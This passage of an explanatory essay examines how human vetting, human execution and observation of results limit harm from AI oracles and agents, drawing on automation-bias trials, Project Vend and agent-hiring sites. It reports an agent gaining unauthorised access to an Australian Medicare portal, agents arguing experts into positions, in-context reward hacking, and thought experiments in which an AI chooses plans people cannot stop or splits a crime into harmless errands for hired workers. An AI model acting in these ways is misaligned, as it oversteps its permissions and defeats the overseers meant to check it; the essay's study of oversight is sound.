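Anthropic also compared real sessions under manual approval with sessions under the automatic check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Overwriting a scratch file counted as 0, deleting rows from a live database as 7, and leaking a company's entire source code as 10. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. The rate was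 lower with the automatic check at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison draws on real projects with real stakes, but users chose how to work rather than being assigned at random. People who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. Flagging could also distort the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safety systems had flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions and 3 in 100 automatic ones. Serious unrequested harm would then have occurred in 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all automatic ones, and the advantage of the automatic sessions would have disappeared. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

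### Professionals and wrong advice

A tester with no stake in the project is a poor model of a doctor or an engineer who vets advice in her own field. But professionals also approve bad advice from machines. This tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it is called automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine.

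The usual explanation for skipped checks is limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which distinguished complacency, a general tendency to rely on the machine, from bias, which is adopting its advice without independently verifying it. They traced both to how people divide their attention. Checking takes effort every time, and when a machine is usually right, a check rarely finds an error. To the operator, skipping the check on the fiftieth answer feels much like a sensible use of time.

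*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately reproduced this sequence. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists classified correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Experience helped a good deal, but even the best group accepted the wrong suggestion or made a different error more than half the time. The suggestions were simulated and wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures don't predict what happens in a clinic.

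Teaching people about AI does not seem to be enough to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the doctors given unaltered recommendations, and the difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. They chose the correct diagnosis in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent for the other group.

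These averages understate the effect of the flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the doctors with flawed advice must have scored only about 62 per cent on the other three. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and about 70 per cent of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. ChatGPT-4o is an old model now, but that matters little here because people had written the errors and the trial measured how doctors responded. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice did reduce accuracy below the unaided level.

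Professionals look better in other trials. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and adopting its error made the pathologists' assessment worse in only 12. The published rate of harm is 0.2 per cent of all assessments, including the thousands in which the AI was right and there was no error to catch. Among the assessments in which the AI was wrong, the rate is 10 per cent. That is still far lower than in the mammography experiment, perhaps because nobody had designed the errors to be tempting.

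*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows why the results vary so much. In the study, 46 doctors, most of them qualified specialists, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from textbooks and guidelines, judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

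Because every doctor had answered first, Chanda and colleagues could separate good vetting from stubbornness. Doctors kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and failed to adopt the AI's answer 35.7 per cent of the time when it was right and they were wrong. These figures are similar to a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, but cover only cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed. The doctors refused bad advice nearly twice as often as good advice, so they were clearly doing more than agreeing with the AI.

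But their resistance depended on the citations. Where no passage seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, 23 of 25 doctors' decisions stayed correct. Where at least one passage seemed to support it, only 8 of 23 did. A passage can be about the right disease without showing that the answer is right, and the doctors often missed this. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may account for part of the gap. Even so, the finding casts doubt on attaching sources as a way to make answers safer, because the sources misled doctors who had been explicitly told to judge them. In another experiment that *AI Consilium* mentions, visual explanations also failed to protect clinicians from biased advice.

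These studies tested advice that the researchers knew was wrong. Many of an operator's decisions have no single right answer, and an AI influences those even more. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a realistic statistical problem. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, they had to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They made four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable options. The agent had instructions to argue for one of the two, chosen at random, without misrepresenting the data.

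The analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86 per cent of the time, when 50 per cent would have meant no influence. Those who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60 per cent of the time when it argued for the other option and 6 per cent when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77 per cent used at least one of the agent's arguments to justify their choices, and 15 per cent acknowledged the source. About half thought that the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

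Both options were defensible, so analysts who followed a good argument for one of them were not making an error. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian report on the study, adds that the agent had less influence on whether analysts recommended expanding the programme. They recommended expansion 54 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and 36 per cent when it did not, a difference on the border of statistical significance. The analysts with an agent also made fewer serious errors of method, 3 among 50 people against 6 among the 11 who had chosen to work without one, though the 11 had less experience. The trial therefore shows that an expert can approve every decision, believe that most of them are her own, and still reach roughly the conclusion the AI favoured, but it doesn't show that the analysts vetted badly.

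### Reviewers who had already worked on the question

Human reviewers were much harder to please in a small study of AI research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in model credit and additional computing time, and asked it to write a paper good enough for the conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers.

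The reviewers rejected both papers. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. In the paper that scored 1, the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the other, thought the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. Both agents had done all the engineering competently and produced complete papers, so a reader judging by the amount of careful-looking work might well have been impressed.

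The reviewers had the unusual advantage of having spent months on the same question. They knew which approaches were promising, which data would be convincing and what earlier researchers had done, so they didn't need to rely on the agent's account of these things. Reviewing in such depth takes days, which is one reason Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

The usual process for reviewing conference papers is much less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Those reviewers were also researchers, but many had only a few hours for each paper and had never worked on its question.

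AI reviewers also examined the agents' drafts. Their record shows that a high rejection rate can be as uninformative as a high approval rate. One reviewer, which each agent consulted repeatedly, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than starting again. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether this reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

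The same doubt applies to the human reviewers, who also rejected everything they saw. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Their verdict is more credible because they identified specific gaps in the reasoning, which other experts can check in the published reviews. Still, two papers are far too few to estimate a catch rate, and they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate because neither deserved to pass.

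### Few decisions, enough time and independent knowledge

Vetting seems to work when a person makes few decisions, has enough time for each and knows something that did not come from the AI. The studies rarely vary these conditions one at a time, so it's hard to say how much each contributes.

The main evidence for *few decisions* is the decline among Anthropic's testers as the prompts accumulated. When the number of decisions can't be reduced, showing people where to look may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, calculated from the judgements of three different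 AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The doctors still made the diagnosis, but software did part of the vetting, and an error that all three models missed might get a green light.

*Enough time* is necessary but not sufficient. The doctors in Pakistan had twelve and a half minutes per case and still followed bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether a measurement from a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments, they corrected a wrong judgement 29 times and changed a right one to a wrong one 38 times. Under time pressure, they still made harmful changes about 7 per cent of the time, but their estimates were further from the truth when they did. Extra minutes probably help most when people use them to consult something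 other than the AI's answer, since rereading a persuasive explanation may only persuade them more.

Independent knowledge gives a reviewer something to compare the answer with. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to corroborate, and that non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with wrong output. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, residents with more training in radiology had about one-eleventh the odds of showing automation bias. With only 20 residents, that figure could easily be due to chance. But it fits the mammography results, where experience roughly doubled the share of correct readings when the advice was wrong, and it suggests that knowing the subject protects people better than a course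 on the weaknesses of AI.

People without that knowledge can admit it, but AI advice seems to discourage them from doing so. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always reply that they did not know. Far fewer did so when the researchers gave them wrong hints from an AI. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the hints, while confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly.

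An operator can protect her own judgment from the AI's influence by writing it down before she reads the answer. The hypothetical manager might estimate each morning how much water the greenhouse needs before she opens the schedule. If she expects about 150 minutes of watering and the schedule comes to 240, she has a reason to look further that doesn't depend on the AI's explanation. The analysts' experience suggests that this won't always work, since most who had stated a preference gave it up when the agent argued against it. The method is also practical only for plans. She can make one estimate a day for the whole greenhouse, but she is unlikely to make twelve, and a programmer who gets hundreds of permission prompts a day can't form an independent opinion about each one.

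## Carrying out the actions

After the manager of the hypothetical greenhouse accepts the day's schedule, someone still has to open the valves. An oracle by definition leaves this work to a person, which is much of the reason it is considered safe. Whether it deserves that reputation depends on how much protection the half-hour she spends carrying out the schedule adds to the ten minutes she has already spent checking it.

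### What a person adds at the valve

The manager adds a delay, because she spends about two and a half minutes on each of her twelve valves. Suppose the schedule contains an error that would flood every bed, and water starts to spill from the first bed after ten minutes. By then she has opened four or five valves, and she can leave the others shut. Motorised valves could all have opened at six o'clock. But the delay only helps because she is there to see the water. If she never looked up from the schedule, every bed would still flood, the last about half an hour after the first.

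Manual work also limits the scale of a mistake. If the same bad schedule went to 500 greenhouses, motors could carry it out everywhere within a minute, whereas manual valves would need 500 people, some of whom would probably object. This reduces the damage even when one manager notices nothing. It does little to prevent harm from an action that does all its damage the first time, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

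The manager also learns things by being there. On her way to bed nine, she finds an electrician kneeling beside an open socket, so she leaves that valve shut. The schedule was sound when she approved it, and neither she nor the AI could have learned about the electrician from moisture readings. Her decision is technically step approval, but she could make it only because the job had taken her there.

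A person can also refuse to carry out an action. If the owner approves a schedule that would wash fertiliser into a neighbour's pond, the manager can decline to open the valves. The owner then has to persuade her, replace her or open them himself. If he can replace her quickly, her refusal may only delay the harm. When a motor operates the valves instead, it opens whichever ones its controller selects, so nobody can refuse at this step.

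Legal responsibility protects the pond less directly. The manager has a reason to be careful because she may be held liable if the fertiliser kills the fish. But the threat of punishment only deters someone who has some idea of the danger. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that, in criminal law, the guilt of a person who carries out someone else's plan depends on what she knew and intended as well as on what she did.

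### Does human execution make an oracle safe?

The argument for relying on human execution roughly holds in the greenhouse, but it becomes less reliable as the AI becomes more capable. The argument is that harm requires action, only people can act on an oracle's answers, and people will not carry out a plan they see is harmful, so the oracle's harmful plans will not be executed.

Harm requires somebody to act, but that person need not be the operator. Anyone who reads a recipe for a poison can use it. Reading an answer can also affect what the operator does next. Armstrong's essay *Tools versus agents* asks whether it would be safe even to read a superintelligent AI's list of plans. If the AI kept adjusting the list to its readers' likely reactions, it might end up with a single plan so seductive that they felt compelled to adopt it. Armstrong did not claim that this would happen, only that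 the possibility was worth remembering.

Only people act on an oracle's answers, but they may do so by starting a machine. Armstrong expected that an effective plan from such an AI would probably include instructions for people to type a sequence of commands. A program then does the rest at its own speed. If that program is another AI, people stop carrying out the plan after a few keystrokes. Yudkowsky disputed Karnofsky's view that software naturally makes suggestions and leaves the acting to people. He pointed out that cars apply stability control without asking the driver first, and that nobody builds factory robots as bracelets with blinking lights that show a worker how to move.

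The claim that people will refuse a harmful plan assumes they can recognise one. If a plan is long and technical, they have to judge it by the AI's summary. In Armstrong's example, an AI chooses its summaries by whether people will later agree that they were good. It could recommend lobotomising everyone and describe this as a cure for everyone, since nobody would be left to disagree. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI need not mislead anybody. An oracle recommends a DNA sequence that will supposedly produce a protein that cures cancer, and no human can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. Programs now predict folding far better than in 2012, but a person who consults one is trusting a second machine. The technician who makes the protein has no better grounds for refusing than the person who approved it.

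The argument therefore depends mainly on vetting. In the invented figures used earlier, ten schedules in a year would have damaged the crop, and the manager refused seven of them at her desk. If she learns nothing new on her round, she will carry out the other three. If she sees something at a plant bed that makes one of them dangerous, she may stop that one too, for a total of eight. The remaining two look fine both on paper and in the greenhouse, so carrying them out herself only slows the damage.

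Having a human carry out the actions slows harm down and limits its scale. It adds further protection in two situations, when the person learns something while doing the work and when she can refuse an action that somebody else approved. Yudkowsky tried to work out precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and admitted that he had not made much progress.

People can also stop partway through a plan. Armstrong imagined a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then everybody else in turn. An agent could work through the list, but people would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop, even if the AI had disguised the plan. Armstrong argued that this apparent advantage of human execution would change which plans the AI proposed. A plan that people will abandon achieves nothing, so an AI that predicts their behaviour would rank it low. The top plans would be ones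 people could not stop once they had begun, or would not want to stop until it was too late. Those plans would also tend to bring people back to the AI for more advice, because most plans work better with its help.

Armstrong's argument depends on how the AI scores a plan. If the score reflects what would happen if people carried out the whole plan, the list of killings might rank highest, and people would read it and refuse to act on it. If the score reflects what would happen after people were shown the plan, the AI favours plans that people will finish. A commenter on the essay pointed out that this could also improve the advice, because a plan that people would reject is a poor way to achieve anything. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how well people can tell a reasonable plan from one that only looks reasonable.

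An oracle that is simply mistaken poses an easier problem. Its bad plans weren't selected to get past people, so many of them will look wrong to the person carrying them out, and her willingness to stop is an important safeguard.

### Following a protocol, pressing "send" and acting for someone else

Suppose a laboratory technician follows a printed protocol that an oracle wrote and a senior scientist approved. She handles every tube herself, but she may know little about what she is making. She can stop if she notices that a solution has turned cloudy when it should be clear, but she can't work out the product's purpose from a list of temperatures and volumes. Her training may also discourage her from acting on a suspicion, because departing from a protocol usually spoils the result. She can make better use of what she notices if the protocol describes what she should see at each stage and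 names someone to call when she sees something else.

The laboratory could replace the technician with a robot. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (2026) describes agents in which a language model requests an action, and the software around it, called a harness, passes the request to equipment that can include laboratory robots. A robot would follow the protocol at least as closely as the technician, but it would stop at the cloudy solution only if someone had thought to measure cloudiness.

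A clerk who presses "send" on letters drafted by an AI is in an even weaker position, because she learns nothing about a letter by pressing a button. She adds protection only if she reads the letter first, which is vetting. If she sends 200 letters a day without reading them, her role is nominal, and a program that held each letter for an hour would delay them more than she does.

In a similar case from medicine, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that an AI that drafts orders for a clinician's approval has less agency than one that places orders itself. The first system is permitted to do less, but patients benefit from that restriction only if the clinician reads the drafts. The review recommends human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence actions, which it contrasts with a "nominal final review".

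The person carrying out a plan is more likely to catch an error in it if someone else approved it. Suppose a greenhouse owner approves the watering schedule and the manager opens the valves. The manager has her own knowledge of the beds and no stake in defending the owner's decision. But each may rely on the other to catch mistakes. The owner may approve a doubtful schedule because he assumes the manager will notice if it is wrong, and the manager may open the valves because she assumes the owner has checked it.

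A second person who knows nothing about the danger gives no protection. Krook recounts the case of Saunders, who poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate part of it and handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife. She could have prevented the death by keeping the apple, but she had no reason to.

### People as an AI's hands

In all these cases a person consults the AI and then decides what to do, but some AI systems now direct people. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a month in which the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. According to its instructions, people at Andon Labs, an AI safety company that helped run the experiment, could restock or inspect the shop for an hourly fee and would answer questions for free. The model acted as an agent by deciding what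 to stock and what to charge, though it relied on people to fill the refrigerator.

Having humans carry out the model's actions did not protect the shop from its bad decisions. The shop's steepest loss came when the model bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Andon Labs staff acted as the wholesaler and stocked the shelves, so they could probably have refused, but the experiment was meant to test how the model would manage, which gave them a good reason to go along with it. On another occasion, the model told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This plan was not carried out, because the model had no body and had not asked anyone to go in its place.

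In the second phase, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper newer models and better tools but no way to pay for anything, so it always had to check with a human before buying. Anthropic deliberately kept this step human so that someone could refuse a purchase. Employees stopped other mistakes because they happened to be reading the conversation. The shopkeeper and a second AI agent, which acted as its chief executive, were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, but they cancelled the plan when an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, until another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the pay was well below California's minimum wage. The two employees who intervened were vetting the AI's plans rather than carrying them out,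 and each knew something the AI had missed.

Andon Labs has since given its agents that authority. According to Fortune (2026), the company now runs shops and cafés without human "decision-makers". When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Fortune calls these workers' protections meaningful. A barista who works there every day may also notice when an instruction makes no sense, because she can see the customers, the stock and the results of yesterday's instructions.

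A person hired by an AI for a single errand sees much less. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs to people. Semafor reports that one offer paid $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington, and that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer after it detected that supplies were low. Krook quotes an advertisement for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at a club in Barcelona at exactly 7:30. RentAHuman's company profile at Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, also mentions a laundromat managed by AI.

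Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Posters had submitted 99 of them, about a third, through channels meant for software. This figure doesn't show how many jobs autonomous agents posted, because people can use those channels too and programs can also use the ordinary website. Workers couldn't tell from the site's labels either, since the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 advertisements, including all 99 submitted through the software channels.

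Very little of this work seems to have been done. Semafor reports more than 11,000 job advertisements, but Mehta and Deshkumar found that the site's own total matched the number of places for workers in the 303 jobs, 12,049, so the larger figures probably count places rather than jobs. Their paper gives inconsistent numbers for how many places had been filled, but even the highest, 295, is only about 2 per cent. The site is therefore better evidence of what an AI could ask people to do than of work they have actually done.

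Hired workers can refuse a task, but one that serves a crime may look harmless to them. Seven of the jobs required workers to phone a public library and send the answers, in a fixed format, to an address where software collected them. Mehta and Deshkumar classified these jobs as reconnaissance. The jobs may have been innocent, and the workers could not have known. Krook describes how an AI could exploit this by dividing a crime into harmless-looking tasks. To prepare a bank robbery, it might pay one person to rent a van and another to teach somebody to pick locks. Both might refuse if they knew about the robbery.

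This takes away most of what human execution added in the greenhouse. The manager knew the beds and could see where the water went, whereas each hired worker knows only one errand. The limit on scale also weakens, because a single advertisement can recruit many people. Mehta and Deshkumar found one that offered up to 500 people a dollar each to follow a social media account.

Legal responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Under the "innocent agent" rule that Krook describes, a person who unknowingly carries out a crime is not guilty, and responsibility passes to whoever arranged it. The rule works if a human user told the AI to plan the robbery. But suppose the user only asked the AI to make money, and the AI set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee it, the workers may not have known about it, and the law does not treat the AI as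 a person. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap. He proposes, among other things, making users and workers liable for commonly known risks, even if they intended no harm. That would give workers a reason to ask questions, although an AI that had concealed the plan could also lie in reply.

Somebody who sees all the advertisements might notice more than any one worker. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to screen for things like requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another service. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 jobs, only one of them wrongly, but none would flag a request to rent a van. The rules would probably do worse on new advertisements, because Mehta and Deshkumar had already read and classified these ones before writing them.

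### When an output becomes an action

An AI doesn't need a person to carry out its answers if software can do it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, explains that Claude never runs anything on its own. Claude writes a request in a set format, then the programmer's code or Anthropic's servers perform the operation and return the result to the model. Programmers who want control over this step can write their own code for it, which could, for example, wait for a person's approval. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a ready-made component called Tool Runner manages the exchange automatically.

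Suppose the AI in the invented greenhouse writes "valve 4, 20 minutes". This is a recommendation when it appears on the manager's screen, but if a program reads the line and opens the valve, the AI has watered the bed. The difference lies in the equipment that receives the answer, so nobody could detect it by studying the model or the answer. A safety review of the AI can therefore go out of date if a contractor connects the valves the following week, even if the AI hasn't changed.

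*From Recommender to Actor* (Rashid, 2026) proposes four criteria for when an output stops being information and becomes an intervention in the world. Rashid's essay about the paper, *When the Machine Starts to Act*, explains them in plain terms: the system can affect something beyond itself (causal efficacy), it decides for itself how to do the job (autonomy), the result is difficult to reverse (irreversibility), and something important is at stake, such as people's rights or their trust (moral salience). When all four are met, people have delegated what Rashid calls executable authority.

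Using all four questions to define an action causes a problem when the AI controls a motorised valve. If the AI gives bed four one extra minute of water, the effect is easy to correct and matters to nobody, but the AI has still acted because water has flowed. Flooding a bed of seedlings, by contrast, is hard to undo and destroys somebody's crop. The first question is enough to tell an action from advice, and the other three seem more useful for deciding which actions should wait for a person.

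Rashid's main worry is that, for convenience, people will gradually remove the pause between knowing and doing, when they can ask whether to act at all. Rashid began using an agent to keep up with news and new tools, and before long it was adjusting the computer's settings. The pause is valuable only if somebody uses it to think, and the clerk with 200 letters does not. But once software acts immediately on every answer, even a more careful person has no chance to think first.

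To preserve some control, Rashid recommends *traceability* (a record of how each action came about), *reversibility* (chances to interrupt or undo it), and *containment* (limits on what the system may do without confirmation or at all). In the hypothetical greenhouse, the owner could log the reading behind every watering, install a switch that closes all the valves, and limit each run of a valve to 30 minutes. The time limit would restrict the damage from a bad schedule, much as the manager's walking pace did. It would not keep valve nine shut while the electrician was working beside it, and the switch would help only if someone saw him.

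## Observing results and feeding them back

An emergency switch is useful only to someone who notices that something is wrong. Once the valves in the invented greenhouse are open, the manager can still limit the harm from a bad schedule by observing its effects. Reporting those effects to the AI is a separate step that lets it correct its mistakes, but can also lead to a series of answers that improve the meter readings and ruin the crop.

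### The rate of harm and the delay

Observing results lets the operator catch problems that vetting missed. Two of the ten damaging schedules in the earlier figures looked fine until the manager had carried them out, so she can only limit their damage by noticing it early.

When harm continues at a steady rate until somebody stops it, the total damage is roughly the rate multiplied by the delay. If a greenhouse valve sticks open and wastes 40 litres of water an hour, a manager who hears it after 15 minutes loses 10 litres. If nobody enters the greenhouse for 24 hours, she loses 960. The delay includes the time before anyone looks and the time it then takes to reach somebody who can stop the harm.

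This estimate doesn't work for harm that happens all at once, such as the leak of a confidential file, but noticing the harm can still prevent similar mistakes later.

The range of problems an observer can notice also matters. A leak alarm would reveal the stuck valve sooner, but only because its installer had thought of leaks. On her round, the manager might notice a leak, a broken window or a smell of mould without planning to look for any of them.

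### An unnoticed break-in

An incident in Australia shows how long the delay can be. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November. The dates below are Australian. It was still 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI's security team works, when the agent opened the files.

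| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
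| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

The incident went unnoticed for the first 54 days because nobody had looked. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, so the company evidently had a record of what the agent did. But a record doesn't count as observation until a person or a program examines it. Checking the agent's findings on medical spending might not have exposed the incident, since nobody can tell from a correct figure how the agent obtained it.

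The delay lasted another 29 days because OpenAI had not told anyone who could close the portal. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it was better to warn people with partial information. When OpenAI did write to the agency, it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox.

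The people who ran the portal had not noticed the breach. Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, and according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed it. An operator who relies on the victims of a mistake to report it may therefore hear nothing.

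As far as anyone has reported, the delay did not increase the damage. The agent opened the files in June, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or kept its access. But the portal remained open to anyone else who found the same weakness. Australia's home affairs minister said in November that the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is right, OpenAI's 29 days were about 70 times as long as it now takes for a discovered weakness to be exploited.

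OpenAI has since shortened both parts of the delay. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports his claim that this let OpenAI notify the New South Wales government within 48 hours of another improper access. Searching old records is much more expensive. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models help review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and had informed more than 100 organisations. People could not read that much data, so a company that operates agents on this scale has to automate much of its observation or go without it.

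The Australian government plans to make companies report such incidents. On 10 November it accepted every recommendation of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting and a new regulator, and it intends to introduce the law in 2027, according to Reuters journalist Jose in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days but not necessarily the 54, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't found. Harsh penalties for what a report reveals could also discourage companies from looking. That may be why companies that report promptly are expected, according to HeadTopics, to get some protection.

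### Open and closed loops

The loop is closed when the AI receives the results of its earlier answers and they affect its next one, and open when it receives no information about those results. The manager closes the loop when she types in her meter readings, as a sensor does when it sends them automatically. If she gives the AI only the date and the weather forecast each morning, the loop is open, even if she observes the plants carefully herself.

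A closed loop can correct errors that nobody has diagnosed. Suppose the AI recommends 20 minutes of watering for bed four, but dirt in the valve cuts the flow to 60 per cent. With an open loop, the bed gets 12 minutes' worth of water every day. If the manager reports that the soil is dry, the AI can raise its recommendation to about 33 minutes, which gives the bed the intended amount even if neither of them knows about the dirt.

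The same process can push a greenhouse towards the wrong goal. Suppose a water setting x runs from 0 to 10, and the moisture meter gives a score equal to x. The crop yields 10x − x² crates of tomatoes a week, because some water helps the plants but too much drowns their roots. The yield rises to a peak of 25 crates at a setting of 5, then falls. The AI sees only the meter's score and has instructions to improve it. It starts at 3 and recommends 2 more units each week, as long as the last increase raised the score.

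| Week | Water setting | Meter score | Yield in crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The first increase helps, which gives everyone a reason to trust the meter. After that the score keeps rising by 2 a week while the yield falls by 4 crates and then by 12. An AI that receives only the score can't tell the helpful increase in week 2 from the harmful one in week 4. Each answer also makes sense given the results of the previous one, so the manager could check all four against the meter and approve them.

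The delay does more harm here than with the stuck valve because the weekly loss grows. Compared with the best setting, the greenhouse loses 4 crates in week 3 and 16 in week 4. That is 20 crates over two weeks in the closed loop, compared with the 8 it would have lost at a constant setting of 7.

A person who looks at the plants in week 3 may see yellow leaves long before the harvest confirms the damage. She can turn the water down at once, which helps even if no one tells the AI. She can also give the AI the yields. With 21, 25 and 21 crates at settings of 3, 5 and 7, the AI has enough information to work out that the yield peaks at 5. But another measurement helps only if it tracks what the manager wants. If she reports leaf colour instead, the AI might recommend more nitrogen fertiliser, which can give tomato plants plenty of green leaves and little fruit.

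Her main contribution is therefore to notice when the score no longer reflects the condition of the crop. If she reports only the meter readings, typing them in by hand makes no difference, because the AI receives the same numbers a sensor would send. But she is standing among the plants when she collects the readings, so she can also see how the plants are doing, while a sensor measures only moisture.

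### Language models and the scores they receive

Language models can also drift towards a misleading score during a single task, without further training. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024) is an early study of reward hacking that happens "in-context", meaning that the text given to the model changes but its stored parameters don't. In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement from simulated users, and the tweets became more toxic as engagement rose. Engagement corresponds to the moisture score in the invented greenhouse, and toxicity to the damage that the meter doesn't register.

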